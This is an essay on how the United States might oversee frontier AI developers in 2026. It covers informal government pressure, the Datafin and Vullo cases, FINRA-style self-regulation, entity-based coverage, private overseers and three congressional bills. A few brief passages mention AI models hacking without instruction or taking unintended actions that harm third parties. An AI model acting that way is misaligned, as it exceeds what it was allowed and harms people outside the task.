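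Much of Brito's criticism applies to the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, which came by private letter and without a published standard. The letter was an order rather than a threat, but it probably worked as a threat to other developers, who could see what might happen to their own models.

Álvarez Ugarte accepts that threats are a normal part of lawmaking, since officials usually say what they want before they draft a rule. The main problem is secrecy, which also makes lobbying hard to police. A lawsuit over the Biden administration's pressure on social-media companies gave Álvarez Ugarte a rare record to study. Of the 92 events from 2021 described in one court decision, 67 were emails, calls or meetings, and 23 were public statements or announcements.

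Álvarez Ugarte would therefore make officials keep records of these contacts and disclose them regularly. For AI, a public log could list each request to a developer, the reason for it and the date it ended, while leaving out details that would help hackers. The log would not stop officials from acting in an emergency. In June 2026 the public learned some of the terms on which Anthropic got its models back only because Bloomberg saw a letter.

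### Datafin and the courts' control of informal power

In November 1986 English judges had to decide whether a court could control the Takeover Panel, an overseer with no legal powers. Datafin, a company set up to buy the printer McCorquodale, was bidding against Norton Opax. It complained to the Panel that the Kuwait Investment Office had helped Norton Opax by buying McCorquodale shares at slightly above Datafin's price. The office stood to earn about £350,000 in fees if Norton Opax won and £35,000 if it lost. The Panel found no proof that the office and Norton Opax had acted together, and Datafin went to court.

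The Panel's lawyers argued that judges could review only powers that came from statute or the Crown, and that the Panel had neither. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987). Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, said the Panel operated "without visible means of legal support" but found plenty of indirect support. For example, the Stock Exchange could expel a member for breaching the Panel's code, and the trade department had left detailed takeover provisions out of its own rules because it relied on the Panel.

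The Panel's lawyers also said that Parliament would step in if the Panel behaved unfairly. Donaldson asked how long that would take, and who would help the victims in the meantime. Lord Justice Lloyd thought self-regulation made judicial review more appropriate, because nobody else was supervising the Panel. *Datafin Redux*, which quotes the passage, interprets the case as an example of the courts filling a gap in accountability.

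The judges were cautious in using the power they had claimed. They found no grounds to overturn the Panel's decision, and Donaldson said courts should normally let such decisions stand and correct any error of law afterwards. Otherwise a company could sue simply to delay a bid. The judges gave their reasons on 5 December, eleven days after the Panel's ruling on 24 November. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a court that moved as quickly could have ruled on them while they were still in force.

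A summary of the case, *Regina v Take-over Panel, ex parte Datafin PLC*, quotes Donaldson as excluding from the courts' control bodies whose only power comes from the consent of those they judge. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports by agreement, so it would probably fall outside the courts' control in England. If the government refused to buy any model that METR had criticised, METR's position would be closer to the Panel's.

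AISI is part of the government, so its public character is easier to establish. But it neither certifies nor blocks models, which leaves a court few decisions to review. A minister's warning that a law may follow is not a decision either. Álvarez Ugarte finds that courts in Europe and Latin America have not treated threats of regulation as a legal problem.

*Datafin* does not bind American courts, but the September Accord's independent audits could raise the same question in the United States. If the Commerce Department began restricting models after a bad audit, a private auditor's opinion would have legal consequences, and a developer would want some way to challenge it.

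### Vullo and the line between persuasion and coercion

American courts limit official threats, mainly to protect free speech. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, had threatened insurers with enforcement unless they cut ties with it and other groups that promoted guns. The Supreme Court ruled for the NRA in May 2024, holding that it had plausibly claimed a violation of the First Amendment, according to Axios' *Supreme Court sides with NRA over First Amendment lawsuit* (2024). The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true.

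According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's (2024) summary of the unanimous opinion, Vullo was free to criticise the NRA but could not threaten companies she regulated in order to suppress its advocacy. The Court relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 case in which a Rhode Island commission had pressed distributors not to carry certain books. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* quotes the principle that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly".

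This principle would have done little to help developers resist most of the pressure they faced in 2026. An official who asks a company to stop its model from helping hackers is not trying to suppress an opinion, and neither were the officials who asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. *Vullo* would matter if an official threatened to restrict a company's models because it had criticised the president, or told a cloud provider to drop a developer for its political views. The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether officials were punishing the company for its views or choosing their suppliers.

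Officials of either party can misuse this sort of pressure. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, argues that the Trump administration redirected government coercion over speech, for example towards advertising agencies and broadcasters, rather than ending it. In *Against Jawboning*, Derek Bambauer objects to officials, whoever holds office, regulating online content through informal threats made at the edge of their authority or beyond it.

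Even a strong claim is hard to prove. A month after *Vullo*, in the case about social-media companies, the Supreme Court found the evidence insufficient despite thousands of pages of messages. Álvarez Ugarte adds that companies seldom sue, so cases tend to arise only when an outsider such as the NRA is harmed. An AI developer that depends on the government for contracts, export permission and early warning of security threats has good reason to settle quietly.

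### A supervised self-regulatory organisation

A statute could provide the notice, reasons and right of appeal that informal pressure lacks. Congress would still have to decide who should hold the new powers. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), in which the industry writes binding rules under the supervision of a government agency.

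Mark Thomas takes as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which governs more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities. FINRA can fine or expel members, who can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then to a federal court. The industry funds FINRA through fees, and FINRA's $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as the SEC's.

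The main attraction of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI is that every developer would face the same rules, so a careful one would not lose business to a careless rival. An SRO could also pay engineers about $1 million a year, which the government cannot, and update its tests quickly. FINRA's minor rule changes, for example, take effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. In Thomas's example, a model that scores above a set threshold for biological risk has to pass further tests before release. If the developer releases it without passing them, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the company.

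The idea spread quickly. Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and told Axios it should be running by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA that would report to the SEC.

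An SRO still needs to face the threat of government rules. Thomas expects that, left alone, developers would write one set of rules that met the statute's minimum and then stop. The supervising agency should therefore be able to request a rule by a deadline, and to write its own if the SRO's response is inadequate. Some existing agencies have part of this power. The federal energy regulator can order its industry body to propose a standard but cannot punish a poor response, while the SEC can rewrite the rules of any SRO it supervises.

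This threat is more credible than most because the agency can carry it out without a new vote in Congress. But the agency must also be able to write the rule. Thomas would build CAISI into the supervisor, but CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would pay for only ten engineers at the salary he expects the SRO to offer, and no computers.

The most obvious objection is capture, in which the regulated companies come to control the regulator. An AI SRO might have only a dozen members, each rich and politically influential. In April Thomas proposed a board seat for every member firm. By July he preferred elected industry seats and a majority of two or three for independent governors. A new independent governor would need support from most of the industry governors and most of the sitting independent ones, which should exclude both industry loyalists and people whom the industry would ignore.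 But on a board with ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate they thought too strict.

Finance may also be a poor guide for AI. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, and that compliance costs would hardly deter newcomers who must already spend billions on computing. The greater difficulty is that nobody can test whether a model is safe as clearly as an examiner can check whether a broker took a customer's money. Thomas favours rules about process because auditors can verify them more easily. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also had its processes audited, but researchers found that certification brought no average improvement in pollution.

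Political control is harder to prevent. Thomas writes that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervising agency will follow the White House. He would protect the SRO by allowing only its own board to remove board members. The Cato Institute points to a conflict between that independence and the Constitution. Congress generally cannot give a private body power to coerce companies unless public officials keep ultimate control. The arrangement may be unlawful if officials have too little control, but a lot of control makes the SRO slow and political, the problems it was supposed to avoid.

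The history of securities regulation supports the Cato Institute's concern. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the exchanges to lead while government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and discipline. More recently, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, an appeals court concluded at an early stage of the lawsuit that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

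Thomas proposes limiting the subjects on which the supervisor can edit rules, and requiring public comment, stated reasons and court review. These are largely the protections that Brito found missing from agency threats. They would make interference more visible, but a hostile supervisor could still hold up an SRO by refusing to approve its rules.

The plan also needs an act of Congress. As a stopgap, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary body and exempt it from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then limit their purchases to developers that met the body's standards. This could start much sooner, but it would rely on the government's purchasing power, so a developer with few federal customers could stay out.

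### Supervising the company as a whole

A statute has to say whom it covers, whatever body holds the powers. Many proposals base coverage on the amount of computing used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, would base it on the company instead. Their sample text applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research.

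They argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from a new kind of training and from spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a California bill that year. Compute is also difficult to define. A statute would have to specify whether to count things such as failed training runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data.

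In one respect, a threshold based on dangerous behaviour would be worse than one based on spending, because a developer could avoid regulation by not testing for that behaviour.

Some risks also do not come from any single model. A developer may fail to protect a secret training method, or hire a saboteur. A company might also have one model above the compute threshold and run nine models below it together as a team. A rule for large models would cover only the first, while a supervisor of the company could examine the team, the company's security and how staff use all ten models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

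The obvious gap is that a small company could find a cheap way to build a dangerous model and not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for triggers that combine different measures, and do not rule out some regulation of models. Thomas would let the supervisor designate companies case by case, although he wants this mainly for firms that structure themselves to evade the rules.

Supervising a whole company also gives officials a lot of discretion, which an administration could use to burden a developer it disliked. A statute could allow appeals and list the subjects that supervisors may investigate. But every limit on investigations also shows the company what supervisors will not examine. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave this choice open, because their proposal is about whom to regulate and is compatible with light or strict duties.

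### Licensed private overseers

Other proposals would let private bodies oversee firms under a government licence. The strongest argument for them is that competition could improve the tests, because rival overseers have a reason to find better ones, while a single regulator may keep using a bad test for years. Thomas's April article describes three such proposals, and the Cato Institute adds another.

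| Proposal | Must developers take part? | Who sets the standards | What a developer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Yes | An expert group organised by the government | A licensed auditor's approval to deploy |
| Private governance | No | Competing private bodies that the government certifies | Protection from some lawsuits |
| California's SB 813, pending in April 2026 | No | A state commission | Liability benefits |
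| Several specialised bodies (Cato Institute) | If their models exceed a federal threshold | Private bodies, above a federal minimum | Permission to deploy, by a federal agency's decision |

Private governance, like the SRO, includes a threat. If one member's safety failure leads the government to decertify the overseeing body, all the members lose their legal protection, so they have reason to join a strict body and watch one another. Thomas objects that the plan also allows small bodies for niche uses, where a developer with only one or two fellow members would face little peer pressure. The government could require a minimum number of members, but he thinks the result would be an SRO without the public rule-making.

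Legal protection may also be worth too little to companies. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would not pay for a $5 billion safeguard to keep its protection, even if the safeguard would remove the risk entirely.

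To deal with the constitutional problem, the Cato Institute's plan would have private bodies design and run tests, but only public officials could make the final decision to block a model or punish a company. Each body would work under an agency with existing expertise in its subject. For example, the federal cybersecurity agency might supervise a body for hacking risks, and the health department one for biological risks. The federal minimum is meant to prevent developers from shopping around for the easiest overseer.

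The plan is less suited to risks that no existing agency handles. A cybersecurity agency could measure how well a model can hack, but the Cato Institute names no agency with experience of testing whether a model will hack without being instructed to. CAISI could do this testing, but the plan gives it mainly a coordinating role.

### The congressional proposals of December 2026

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which the news site Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep theirs.

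Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Wu's argument that early rules rest on poor information and last too long supports this approach. The regulator could learn from its evaluations and reserve its power to block for the worst cases. The threat of using that power would also back any guidance it published. But a developer might again learn what officials objected to only after building the model, as Anthropic did in June. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing its reasons each time, so that later developers knew what to expect.

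Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Prior approval is the most direct way to address irreversible harm, because a fine after a catastrophe comes too late. It would also let a politically motivated department delay a company's main product. The Cato Institute's suggestions for other blocking decisions would reduce that risk. They include fixed deadlines for the agency, a rule on whether a company can release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal, and a designated federal court. Approval at release would still do little about accidents inside a laboratory, where the July break-ins began.

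The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further. It would station government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would give a victim such as Hugging Face a more direct claim than California has in its suit against OpenAI under older laws.

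Evaluators who work beside a company's engineers may come to share their outlook or hope for a job there. Congress could require evaluators to rotate between companies and restrict where they work afterwards. But evaluators kept outside a company may have to rely on what it chooses to show them, as METR did with Anthropic.

Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. A company that released a new model every four months would release at least four in that time. However, a new regulator needs time to hire, and a law with a fixed starting date can influence companies before it applies. The EU's law may have done so when Anthropic offered access to Mythos before August 2026.

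The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers and can reintroduce all three proposals. But President Trump, who has promised never to stifle AI, can veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard now has to take a possible veto of these bills into account.
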